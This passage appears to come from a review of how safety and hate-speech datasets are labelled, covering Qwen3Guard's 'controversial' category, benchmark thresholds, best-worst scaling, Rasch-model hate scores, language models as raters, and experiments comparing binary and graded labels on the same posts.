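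"Needs Caution" can also record an annotator's doubt. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later version of the dataset, says the label keeps annotators from unnecessarily marking "uncertain content" as unsafe. An annotator who can't tell what a user is asking for may therefore choose the same label as one who understands the request and knows that policies differ on it.

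*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines its middle label, "controversial", as content whose harmfulness may depend on context or on which different applications may disagree. The developers had few examples of it, so they used conflicts between models to find more:

1. They started with over 1.19 million training samples, some labelled by people and others by a vote among several Qwen models, and divided them into two halves, A and B.
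2. On half A, they trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. One model became strict and tended to answer "unsafe", while the other became loose and tended to answer "safe". The developers chose the proportions by checking results on a validation set.
3. Both models labelled half B, which neither had seen. Where they agreed, the text received their shared label. Where they conflicted, it became "controversial".
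4. The developers then reversed the roles, training two models on half B and using them to label half A.
5. Finally, they used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct errors in the labels, again keeping the training half separate from the half under revision.

(The technical report is inconsistent about step 2. It first says that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, then says that the strict model had the extra safe examples. One of these is presumably a slip.)

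The proportions matter because a classifier learns how common each label is as well as what unsafe texts look like. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples gives a prompt a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Doubling the safe examples should halve the odds to 0.75 to 1, or 43 percent, which changes the label to "safe". A prompt at 95 percent would fall only to about 90 percent and stay "unsafe".

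If one model were trained on twice as many unsafe examples as safe ones and the other on the reverse, their labels would ideally differ only on texts that a model trained on equal numbers of each rates as 33 to 67 percent likely to be unsafe. These ratios are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any pair. The procedure finds texts near the decision boundary, where a model trained on one set of labels gives "safe" and "unsafe" nearly equal probability.

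### The thresholds inside the benchmarks

The table shows the F1 scores of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on seven English test sets of prompts, with "controversial" counted as either unsafe (strict) or safe (loose).

| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
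| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |

Loose mode is better by 12.5 points on OpenAI's set, while strict mode is better by 15.4 points on Aegis. The difference comes from how each test set labels the prompts that Qwen3Guard classifies as controversial.

The scores also limit what share of the controversial prompts each test set could have labelled unsafe. F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged prompts, divided by the number of flagged prompts plus the number labelled unsafe. Strict mode adds the controversial prompts to the flagged ones, so the new F1 must lie between the old F1 and twice the share of controversial prompts labelled unsafe. On OpenAI's set, F1 falls from 81.3 to 68.8, so that share must be below about 34 percent. On Aegis, F1 rises from 76.0 to 91.4, so it must be above about 46 percent.

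A binary benchmark therefore has its own threshold, even if it is unstated. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) notes that evaluations on Aegis always count "Needs Caution" as unsafe, which sets part of that dataset's threshold. The original test set has 639 unsafe, 412 safe and 148 "Needs Caution" items, so under this rule "Needs Caution" items make up 19 percent of the unsafe class. A permissive model that treated them as safe but matched every other human label would have an F1 of only about 0.90.

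OpenAI's test set looks looser partly because it covers fewer kinds of harm. Its categories are sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Qwen3Guard's policy also covers non-violent crime, copyright and political misinformation, so a request for hacking instructions could count as unsafe under that policy but fit none of OpenAI's categories. Test sets can differ in scope as well as strictness, and a strict/loose switch corrects only crudely for scope.

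These differences can reverse a ranking of models. WildGuard, which has no middle label, beats the largest ShieldGemma model by 20 points on Aegis (89.4 to 69.0) and loses to it by 8 on OpenAI's set (72.1 to 80.5). Someone who saw only one of these results could easily mistake a difference in policy for a difference in model quality.

### Is "controversial" really about policy?

Qwen3Guard's strict and loose models learn from the same labels in different proportions, so the procedure doesn't compare two policies. If the labels consistently mark a type of content as unsafe, both models will probably do the same, even if platforms disagree about it. Ding and colleagues give the example of consensual adult content, which X permits with proper labelling and some Reddit communities restrict. Conversely, a garbled prompt could become "controversial" because it is hard to classify, even if every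 platform that understood it would treat it the same way.

Models can disagree even when they apply the same policy, so their disagreement is not reliable evidence that policies conflict. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) had several language models apply a single detailed policy to real conversations. Three leading models produced 191 disagreements. Most of those that the researchers checked by hand involved ambiguous cases in which each model cited a different provision of the policy. By contrast, smaller models misapplied the policy. GPT-5.4 Nano reacted to harmful keywords and ignored the exceptions, so it was stricter than the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 in 93 percent of the cases where they differed.

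There is still a good argument for Qwen3Guard's approach. If policies differ only in their threshold on a shared severity scale, the texts that get different labels are those between the thresholds. Texts near Qwen3Guard's boundary would then include many that similar policies label differently. The large swings on ToxicChat, OpenAI's set and Aegis are consistent with this. But the test sets contain different prompts, so the swings don't show that the same prompt got different labels under two policies.

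An experiment in the technical report also leaves the question open. A 4-billion-parameter model trained without the "controversial" label had an F1 of 70.2 on OpenAI's set and 86.1 on Aegis. With the label, the better mode for each set scored 80.2 and 90.9. This shows that two settings can fit two benchmarks better than one can, but adjusting the binary model's threshold for each benchmark might have produced a similar improvement. A more convincing test would have annotators apply two written policies to the same prompts, then check whether the "controversial" label identifies the prompts on which the policies disagree better than a binary model's uncertain scores do.

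Qwen3Guard's F1 for prompts on FlexBench dropped by 19.2 percent between the strict and loose standards, although the middle category may capture some policy disagreement.

### What the averages hide

The technical report lists an average F1 of 90.0 for the 8-billion-parameter model on the seven English prompt sets, using the better-scoring mode for each set. With one mode for all seven, the average would be 86.2 in strict mode or 86.3 in loose mode, both below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing model with one fixed setting. The choice of mode matters much less on English responses. The published average there is 83.9, and the fixed modes average 83.6 and 82.4, both above the best competitor's 79.9.

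The higher figure for prompts is a fair estimate for an operator who already knows which mode fits its policy, but it should not be compared directly with results from models whose thresholds were not adjusted to each benchmark. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) evaluates Qwen3Guard under both the strict and the loose mapping, as a reference point for a newer guard model.

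## How are graded harm scales built, and can people use them consistently?

A graded scheme has several middle labels to define, instead of the single one in a ternary scheme. Designers of graded schemes can have annotators rate each text, compare texts with one another, or answer narrower questions, with a statistical model converting the answers into a score.

### Rating each text

Some rating scales have written criteria for every level. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026) grades toxic content in Punjabi songs on three levels of severity. A single profanity or a brief mention of something harmful is mild; sustained glorification, objectification or a general threat is moderate; and incitement, graphic content or a named target is severe. These criteria mix the length of a harmful passage with its content, so an annotator could reasonably call a single line glorifying a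 robbery either mild or moderate.

Other scales describe only the two ends and leave annotators to work out what a 3 means. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) describes four faults of rating scales. Two people may give the same item different numbers, and so may one person on different days. Many people favour one region of the scale, such as the middle. The steps are also fixed, so an annotator can't place an item between two of them, but adding steps may overwhelm people and make them less consistent.

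Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested how consistent individual workers were by having them rate 180 words and phrases twice, minutes to days apart, on a nine-point scale from very negative to very positive. The second rating differed from the first in 37 percent of cases, by an average of 1.27 points, and differences were more common after longer gaps.

Harm ratings may also drift because of what annotators have just read. *Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) warns that after reading several highly offensive comments, annotators may no longer find a moderately offensive one offensive. In the threshold model, annotator A must hold one threshold steady to answer yes or no, but four to use a five-level scale.

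However, scales with more levels can sometimes be more reliable. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) found a ten-point scale more reliable than a five-point one for rating summaries.

### Hate and offence on one scale

In *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (Ayele, Jalew and colleagues, 2024), five native speakers labelled each of 8,258 Amharic tweets hateful, offensive or normal. Hateful tweets attack people's group identity, while offensive tweets cause distress without doing so. The annotators then rated the intensity of each hateful or offensive tweet from 1 to 5, and normal tweets counted as 0.

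All five annotators chose the same category for 39 percent of tweets. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.49. This kappa seems to measure agreement on the categories, and the paper reports no separate figure for intensity, so we can't tell how consistently the annotators used the five intensity levels.

The study does show that hateful tweets vary widely in intensity. Even those that all five annotators called hateful had average intensities ranging from 1.4 to 5.

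Ayele and colleagues also found that 72 percent of hateful tweets had an average intensity below 3, which they call the "early warning" stage. Another 17 percent were between 3 and 4, and 11 percent were at 4 or above. They conclude that most hate is low in intensity and that platforms should intervene early. But an annotator who did not call a tweet hateful counted as a 0 in its average. If three annotators rate a tweet 4 and the other two call it normal, its average is 2.4 and it falls in the early warning stage. The averages therefore depend on both severity and how many annotators called the tweet hateful, so 72 percent probably overstates the share of mild tweets.

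To study the line between offensive and hateful tweets, Ayele and colleagues joined the two scales, keeping offensive tweets at 1 to 5 and moving hateful tweets to 6 to 10. Even the most severe personal insult therefore ranks below the mildest insult to an ethnic group. The researchers chose this order, and the annotators never compared the two kinds of tweet.

Models' predictions of the joint score correlated with the annotators' scores at 0.75 to 0.80. Most errors were small. The best model often gave a tweet that annotators had scored 9 a score of 7, 8 or 10, but seldom one below 5. Ayele and colleagues take this as evidence that hate speech is better treated as continuous than as binary.

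However, a model could do well on this test by recognising only the categories. Suppose every tweet's score fell within the range for its majority category, with scores spread evenly over the five levels in that range. A model that identified the category but not the intensity would have a correlation of 0.94. Its errors would also tend to be small, since any score from 6 to 10 for a hateful tweet would be wrong by at most four points. A correlation calculated within the hateful tweets alone would better show whether the models had learned severity.

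### Picking the most and least harmful

In best-worst scaling, the annotator sees a few texts, usually four, and picks the most and the least harmful instead of giving each a number. Suppose A sees the question about asylum housing, the complaint that migrants "don't want to work", the comparison to vermin and the call to burn down a hostel. A picks the call to arson as the most harmful and the question as the least. Those two picks rank five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the complaint and the vermin comparison unranked against each other.

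Each text appears in several groups. *You are an expert annotator* (2024), which uses language models as the annotators, gives the usual formula for the score:

score = (times picked as most − times picked as least) / times shown

The six invented texts from earlier form 15 groups of four, and each text appears in 10 of them. The table shows the scores if an annotator judges all 15 groups and always goes by the texts' severity.

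| Text | Severity | Picked as most | Picked as least | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question about asylum housing | 1 | 0 | 10 | −1.0 |
| 2. Joke about accents | 3 | 0 | 4 | −0.4 |
| 3. "They don't want to work" | 5 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 4. Comparison to vermin | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5. Hope that a hostel burns down | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 6. Call to burn it down tonight | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |

The scores put the texts in the correct order, but the gaps between scores don't match the gaps in severity. Texts 4 and 5 are one point apart in severity and 0.3 apart in score, while texts 3 and 4 are two points apart in severity but only 0.2 apart in score.

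Disagreement can make the scores more informative. If annotators were evenly split over whether text 4 or text 5 is worse, both would score 0.25, which correctly places them close together. Hada and colleagues therefore use split-half reliability instead of standard agreement measures. They randomly divide the answers for each group in two, calculate a set of scores from each half, and correlate the two sets. They repeat this 100 times and average the correlations.

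The dataset has 6,000 Reddit comments. Each comment appeared in eight groups, and six people judged each group, so each comment received 48 judgments. Split-half reliability was 0.88, so a second round of annotation by similar people should produce similar scores. The annotators, all in the United States, were given a broad definition of offensive language and encouraged to follow their instincts, and they didn't have to agree on where offensiveness begins.

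Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a rating scale on 3,207 words and short phrases, using the same number of answers for each method. Split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling needed about 30 percent as many answers to reach 0.95. Reliability differed most for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where it was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale.

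These results may not carry over to harmful posts. Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared methods by number of answers rather than hours of work, and reading four Reddit comments takes much longer than reading four words. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols* found the rating scale more reliable on one of its two sets of summaries. The paper suggests that the wider range of quality in that set may have led annotators to use more of the scale. Collections of posts that run from friendly remarks to calls for murder also have a wide range, so rating scales may be reliable on them too.

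### A score that depends on its neighbours

A best-worst score describes a text's rank among the texts in its dataset. If a text is worse than a share q of a large dataset, the chance that three randomly chosen companions are all milder is q³, and the chance that all three are worse is (1 − q)³. With consistent annotators, its expected score is therefore:

q³ − (1 − q)³

The formula scores a text relative to the rest of the dataset, not by its absolute severity. The median text scores 0 whether the dataset consists of birthday greetings or death threats. Adding a thousand calls to arson would lower the score of the vermin comparison, even though people would still judge it equally harmful.

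The formula also makes scores bunch around the middle, where they are twice as dense at 0 as at either end, however severity is distributed. The normal distribution of scores that Hada and colleagues observed therefore can't show whether severity itself is closer to a normal or an exponential distribution. That difference determines how much information a binary label loses.

A platform can still set a threshold on these scores, but someone has to read the comments first to find out what each score means. Hada and colleagues did this by dividing their scale into five equal bands. The top two bands, above 0.2, contained mostly offensive comments. In another dataset, comments above 0.2 could be much milder or much worse.

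### Ten questions and a correction for each rater

In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) wanted a scale that does not depend on which texts or raters are in the dataset. Their Measuring Hate Speech project starts from an eight-level spectrum. Genocidal speech is at the top, followed by violence, dehumanisation, hostility, bias and neutral speech. Supportive speech and counterspeech, which defends a group against hate, are at the bottom.

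Annotators do not place comments on this spectrum. They first identify the group a comment is about, then answer ten questions, most of which have five ordered answers. The questions cover the comment's sentiment, whether it is respectful, insulting or humiliating, whether it presents the group as inferior or superior, and whether it attacks or defends the group. Others ask whether it dehumanises the group, calls for violence or calls for mass killing. The last asks whether it is hate speech. (*xList-Hate* (2026) also divides hate speech into components, in the form of a checklist.)

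*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, rated by 11,143 annotators in the United States. Each annotator received 20 new comments and 6 from a small reference set that ranges from least to most hateful. Four people were meant to rate each new comment. These overlaps connect all the annotators, so the researchers can compare two people who never rated the same new comment.

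Adding up the answers would treat every step on every question as equal. *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* argues that ordered answers need a conversion before anyone treats them as distances, and recommends the Rasch model, which began as a way to score tests. Kennedy and colleagues use a version with a term for the rater:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ

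Here p_k is the probability that a rater chooses answer k, and p_(k−1) is the probability of the next less hateful answer. The four terms are:

- θ, the hatefulness of the comment, which is the score the researchers want.
- δ, the difficulty of the question, or how hateful a comment must be before people choose the question's more hateful answers.
- α, the rater's own threshold. A rater with a high α is slow to choose more hateful answers. (Kennedy and colleagues call this the rater's "severity", which is easy to confuse with the severity of a text.)
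- τ, the extra hatefulness needed to move from answer k−1 to answer k.

When δ and τ are both 0, a rater choosing between two neighbouring answers picks the higher one with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − α)).

| Comment | Rater with α = −1 | Rater with α = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| θ = 3 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The rater with α = +1 responds to the worse comment exactly as the rater with α = −1 responds to the milder one. A single "agree" could therefore come from a tolerant rater who saw something vicious or a sensitive rater who saw something rude. The shared comments help distinguish these cases. If a rater gives lower answers than others to the same comments, that rater's estimated α rises, and their "agree" on a new comment counts as stronger evidence of hate.

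The questions differ in how severe a comment must be to get a higher answer. Estimates of δ ran from −2.62 for sentiment to 3.11 for genocide, with the general hate speech question at 0.86. For a comment at θ = 1 and a rater at α = 0, with τ still 0, the probability of the higher answer is 0.96 on the respect question (δ = −2.26) and 0.11 on the genocide question. Answers about respect therefore help separate mild comments from neutral ones, and answers about genocide the worst comments from other bad ones.

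### How reliable are the scores?

The comments' scores have a reliability of 0.94, which means that, by the model's estimate, 94 percent of the variation in scores comes from real differences between comments and the rest from error. Individual answers can be far less consistent, because a typical score combines about 40 of them (ten from each of four people). The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of combined measurements, gives 0.94 for 40 independent answers with a reliability of only 0.28 each.

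One person's ten answers are not independent. Someone who misreads a joke as an insult will probably also call it disrespectful and humiliating. Ignoring these links tends to make reliability look higher than it is. Kennedy and colleagues plan to use a model that accounts for them. The team also excluded about a third of the raters, which left 7,619, partly to remove careless answers. A platform that kept everyone's answers would probably get noisier scores.

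The annotators did not use all the answer options consistently. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a version of the scale that merges options to make it work better. Only the sentiment and respect questions keep five options. Insult and attack/defend have four, humiliation has three, and the other five questions have two. A scale can therefore produce a graded score even if people have difficulty with fine steps, because it can combine answers to several yes/no questions with different thresholds.

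The eight levels were also hard to separate. In the reference set, hostile and dehumanising comments had similar average scores, and so did violent and genocidal ones. Kennedy and colleagues suggest merging each pair.

Even so, the score records differences that the hate speech question does not. In *hatespeech 3-class column*, an online discussion about the dataset, a user asks why an insult to white people and a compliment to a Kenyan girl have the same answer, "no", for hate speech. One of the dataset's makers replies that the insult scores 0.46, in the range for mild hate speech, and the compliment scores −4.28, in the range for supportive speech.

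Across the dataset, raters' agreement on the hate speech question accounts for 36 percent of the variation in the score, less than the 44 percent calculated earlier for a binary label with a cutoff one standard deviation above the mean. But some of the variation that the binary question misses is between neutral and supportive comments, a difference that matters little to a moderator who only wants to remove hate.

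### Predicting the scores from text

Kennedy and colleagues trained language models to predict the score of a new comment. Some models predicted the score directly. Others predicted the answers to the ten questions, which the Rasch formula then converted into a score. The table compares the best models with Google's Perspective classifiers by root mean squared error, in the units of the hate score, where lower is better.

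| Model | What it predicts | Error | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | The score | 1.08 | 0.839 |
| RoBERTa-Large | Ten answers, treated as unordered | 1.12 | 0.843 |
| RoBERTa-Large | Ten answers, treated as ordered | 1.13 | 0.841 |
| Perspective, toxicity | Probability of toxicity | 1.56 | 0.655 |
| Perspective, identity attack | Probability of an identity attack | 1.87 | 0.423 |

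When the rater chose "strongly disagree", the ordered version penalizes the model more during training for predicting "strongly agree" than for predicting "disagree". Kennedy and colleagues expected this to help, but it did no better than treating the answers as unordered categories. One likely reason is that the unordered version ignores the order only during training. The Rasch formula restores it when turning the predicted answers into a score.

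This result is about how to train a model on graded answers, and it does not show that binary labels would have worked as well. The lead over Perspective does not show that graded labels are better either, because Perspective was trained on different comments and questions. A fairer test would be to train RoBERTa-Large on the yes/no hate speech answers for the same comments, but Kennedy and colleagues report no such model.

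### Language models as raters

Sachdeva and Boudol gave the ten questions to nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from human answers, then estimated α for each model.

All nine models chose hateful answers more readily than the median human. GPT-5.4 was the closest, with an α of −0.18, and Llama was the furthest, at −1.27. Where a rater with α = 0 has a 50 percent chance of choosing the higher of two answers, GPT-5.4 would have a 54 percent chance and Llama a 78 percent chance. In a wider set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to have a higher α (the correlation was 0.52), which brought them closer to the human raters.

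A single α does not show the large differences between questions. The models were especially likely to answer "yes" to the general hate speech question but generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanises a group or calls for violence or genocide. One comment swears at an immigrant and tells them to learn the language. 65 percent of human raters said it dehumanises its target, but only two of the nine models did. Another comment describes violence against disabled people. Humans and models agreed that it was violent, but 75 percent of humans and only one of the nine models also considered it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models take the severe questions more literally, while calling almost any negative language near a group's name hate speech.

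The models also had trouble with the answer options on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, where the estimated steps between options were out of order. For example, moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" might require less hatefulness than moving from "neither" to "agree". When that happens, "agree" is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment, and the option adds little to the scale. Raters can evidently use a scale badly and still agree well with one another, since the models' Krippendorff's alpha on violence was 0.76, higher than the human raters' 0.70.

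Changing the prompt also moved the thresholds. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, so that the one about genocide came first. Most models became less likely to choose hateful answers, and the change was statistically significant for four of them. The odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by 46 percent. Asking the questions one at a time changed MiniMax M2.5's α from −0.40 to −1.03, although for most models α changed by less than 0.2. A correction for a model's α is therefore safe only for the prompt used to estimate that α.

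How readily the models flagged a comment also depended on its target. All nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall α predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. Subtracting one α per model would leave these differences in the scores.

A scale built entirely from the models' answers ranked 5,990 comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Either scale would probably work for putting comments in order. Setting a threshold requires more care because the two scales space the severe questions differently.

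### What the correction leaves in

The Rasch model corrects for differences between raters, so it cannot detect a bias that they all share. If every α and every θ went up by 1, θ − α would stay the same, and so would every predicted answer. Analysts cannot tell from the data alone whether the comments are more hateful or the raters more sensitive, so they adopt a convention, such as setting the average α to 0.

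A bias that raters share distorts the order of comments if it affects some comments more than others, but not if it affects all of them equally. If every rater finds ordinary remarks in African American English slightly disrespectful, those comments will get higher scores, and reliability will stay high because the raters agree. Kennedy and colleagues propose testing whether individual questions work differently for comments in a particular dialect. Such a test could catch a problem with the respect question by comparing it with the other nine, but it would probably miss a bias that raised the answers to all ten.

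The basic formula also assumes that a question means the same thing to everyone. If one group of raters thinks "dehumanises" requires a comparison to an animal and another thinks it includes any denial of equal worth, a single δ averages the two readings. Analysts can add a term for each combination of group and question, as Sachdeva and Boudol did for each model. But they have to choose the groups in advance, and they cannot tell from the extra terms which reading is right.

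The model also cannot separate ratings that reflect prejudice from ratings that reflect knowledge. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and von Vacano, 2022) found that annotators label comments differently when the target is a group they identify with. A Muslim rater might recognise a coded insult that others miss. To the extent that this lowers the rater's α, the model gives less weight to the ratings that identified the insult.

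Quality checks can have a similar effect. Kennedy and colleagues removed raters whose answers were much more erratic than the model predicted. Many were presumably clicking at random, but someone who consistently rates jokes about disability as worse than threats would also look erratic on a scale where most people rank them the other way round. The remaining raters will tend to share the majority's ranking of severity. They were also all in the United States, so detecting a bias common to American raters would require answers from people elsewhere.

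## What happens when the same posts are labelled in different ways?

A binary dataset and a graded one usually differ in their posts, annotators and definitions of harm as well as in their labelling schemes. To measure the effect of the scheme, researchers have to keep the posts the same and change only the question annotators answer. Few researchers have tried this, and most who did changed more than one thing at once.

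### Three schemes for 4,000 tweets

In *Annotating Hate Speech*, Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019) ran three crowdsourcing tasks on the same 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims or Roma. At least three workers labelled each tweet.

In the binary task, workers decided whether a tweet was hate speech. To qualify, it had to address one of the three groups and either promote or justify hatred, violence or intolerance, or demean, dehumanise or threaten the group. In the rating task, they chose one of five levels:

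- +1: positive
- 0: neutral, ambiguous or unclear
- −1: negative but polite and open to dialogue
- −2: negative and insulting or abusive
- −3: open incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination

The third task used best-worst scaling. Each tweet appeared in four sets of four and ended up with a score from −1 to 1.

Under the binary scheme, 16 percent of the tweets were labelled hateful. Poletto and colleagues report that, on the rating scale, 27 percent were neutral or positive, half were negative but polite, 20 percent were abusive and 2.6 percent were open incitement.

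The binary label hid differences within each class. "Not hateful" covers 84 percent of the tweets, but neutral and positive tweets could make up less than a third of those. Most of the rest were negative but polite, like one of the paper's examples, "Migrants always get a seat and never pay". Its binary label is "no", which a tweet recommending an article on the causes of immigration should also get. Within the "hateful" class, about 105 tweets were open incitement, such as a demand for the death penalty for all Muslims in Europe, but the label does not separate them from ordinary abuse.

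### Turning the grades back into yes and no

Poletto and colleagues then tested how well a classifier could learn each set of labels. They converted the ratings and best-worst scores to yes/no labels, using several cut points. For each version, they trained a support vector machine, a fairly simple classifier, on nine tenths of the tweets and tested it on the remaining tenth. They repeated this until every tweet had been in a test set.

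| Labels | Counts as hateful | Share of tweets | F1, hateful | F1, not hateful | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | "yes" | 16% | 0.354 | 0.899 | 0.627 |
| Rating | below −0.5 | 25% | 0.359 | 0.812 | 0.585 |
| Rating | below −1.0 | 10% | 0.250 | 0.938 | 0.594 |
| Rating | below −1.5 | 4% | 0.047 | 0.978 | 0.512 |
| Best-worst | above 0 | 45% | 0.599 | 0.690 | 0.644 |
| Best-worst | above 0.25 | 26% | 0.439 | 0.832 | 0.635 |
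| Best-worst | above 0.5 | 13% | 0.281 | 0.920 | 0.601 |
| Best-worst | above 0.75 | 4% | 0.060 | 0.977 | 0.518 |

(The shares come from the paper's table of results. Its text gives 41 and 17 percent for the best-worst cuts at 0 and 0.5.)

Poletto and colleagues conclude that best-worst scaling produced the best training data, although they note that an earlier German study had not found ranking better than rating. The macro-F1 score was 0.644 for the top best-worst cut, 0.627 for the binary labels and 0.594 for the top rating cut. We can't use these scores to rank the schemes, because the test labels changed along with the training labels. A high score means that a classifier can easily predict the labels from the words, but the labels may still be poor. If the binary workers had answered "yes" whenever they saw a slur, the classifier would have learned that rule quickly and scored well.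 A fairer test would score every classifier against the same labels, perhaps from experts.

The share of hateful tweets also varies from row to row, which affects the scores. With the best-worst cut at 0, a program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 0.62 on the hateful class, slightly above the classifier's 0.60.

Rows with similar shares of hateful tweets are easier to compare. When about a quarter of the tweets count as hateful, best-worst labels beat ratings by 0.05, but when only 4 percent do, the gap is less than 0.01. No best-worst cut matches the binary labels' share of 16 percent, but interpolating linearly between the two nearest cuts gives a macro-F1 of about 0.61, below the binary labels' 0.627. So best-worst scaling's lead over binary labels seems to come from counting a larger share of tweets as hateful.

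Even with matched shares and a common test set, the experiment would provide little evidence about the value of grades, because none of the classifiers were trained on them. It tests whether a graded question leads to better yes/no labels. A classifier trained on the scores themselves might have learned to tell abuse from incitement, but the table has no results for that distinction.

The cut points also cast doubt on the reported shares for the rating scale. Each tweet's rating is an average of several answers, and only 4 percent of tweets averaged below −1.5, the point below which −2 is the nearest level. Yet Poletto and colleagues put 23 percent in the abusive and incitement groups. Rounding each average to the nearest level would make about 75 percent of tweets neutral or positive, 22 percent negative but polite, and 4 percent abusive or worse. The paper doesn't give the group boundaries,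 so the "negative but polite" half may include many tweets that one worker rated −1 and two rated 0.

They also suspect that workers overuse "yes" in a binary task because they have no milder option. Annotator B did this with the post about migrants who "don't want to work". The binary share of 16 percent lies between the shares for rating cuts at −0.5 and −1.0, which suggests a low threshold for "yes". However, the binary task and the rating cuts may pick out different tweets even if the shares are similar. The paper has no table showing how each tweet marked "yes" was rated, which would settle the question.

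### What the extra detail cost

Payments to workers were almost the same for the binary and rating tasks, but the rating task took about twice as long. Best-worst scaling took the longest and cost the most. The paper gives no amounts, but best-worst scaling requires more reading, which helps explain the difference. With each of the 4,000 tweets in four sets of four, there are 4,000 sets. If three workers judge each set, they read 48,000 tweets in total, compared with 12,000 for either of the other schemes.

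According to Cohen's figures, a binary label that marks 16 percent of texts saves money only if it costs less than about 43 percent as much as a graded rating. Here the binary labels cost nearly as much as the ratings and took about half as long to collect, so the ratings would have been better value. This assumes that workers are equally accurate under both schemes and that severity is normally distributed. The collection times may also include time spent waiting for crowdworkers to take up the job.

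Grades can be quicker to collect than categories. In *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification* (Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu, 2025), annotators followed detailed guidelines to sort Turkish tweets into six categories, from "no hate speech" to threats, and separately rated the strength of any hate speech from 0 to 10 without guidelines. Dehghan and colleagues describe the strength rating as a faster but slightly inferior alternative. Labelling time probably depends more on how many rules annotators must check than on how many options they have.

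### Leaving "hate speech" out of the question

In *Annotating for Hate Speech*, Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020) tried to improve yes/no labels by asking annotators narrower questions instead of whether a post is hate speech. They argue that people have different thresholds for hate speech, so researchers should apply the threshold after annotation.

Twelve people labelled 15 Maltese news comments as hate speech or not, using the definition in Malta's criminal code. Another twelve answered a series of questions about the same comments:

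1. Is the attitude positive, negative or neutral?
2. If it is negative, does it target an individual or a group, and which group?
3. How does the writer express it? The options are a derogatory term, generalisation, insult, sarcasm, stereotype, suggestion or threat.
4. If there is a suggestion, does it call for violence?

The researchers then converted these answers to yes or no. They argue that a comment is hate speech if it is negative, targets a minority and contains a suggestion or threat. Under that rule, the post about migrants who "don't want to work" would not be hate speech, because it stereotypes migrants but contains no suggestion or threat.

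Raw agreement was 76.8 percent in the binary group and 84.6 percent in the other. The paper gives Fleiss' kappa as 0.54 and 0.69, and Randolph's kappa as 0.48 and 0.58, but these two sets of values seem to be swapped. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at 50 percent when there are two answers, so raw agreement of 76.8 percent gives (0.768 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.54, and 84.6 percent gives 0.69. With two answers, Fleiss' kappa can't be higher than Randolph's, because its estimate of chance agreement is never below 50 percent. Fleiss' kappa was therefore probably 0.48 in the binary group and 0.58 in the other.

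There were only 15 comments, so one or two difficult ones could account for much of the gain. The conversion also hides some disagreement. Annotators agreed far less on how a writer expressed a negative attitude than on the attitude or its target, but if one annotator calls a comment an insult and another calls it a stereotype, their disagreement disappears when both labels lead to "no".

### One question or two

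A ternary label can come from one three-way question or from two yes/no questions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) compared these approaches in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, using tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. According to slides about the experiment, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), 1,007 annotators each labelled 20 tweets. Some chose between hate speech, offensive language and neither. Others answered one yes/no question and were asked the second only if their first answer didn't settle the label.

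Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, give the results. The last column is the remainder, which should be mostly "neither".

| Question format | Hate speech | Offensive | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One three-way question | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| "Hate speech?" and, if no, "Offensive?" | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| "Offensive?" and, if yes, "Hate speech?" | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

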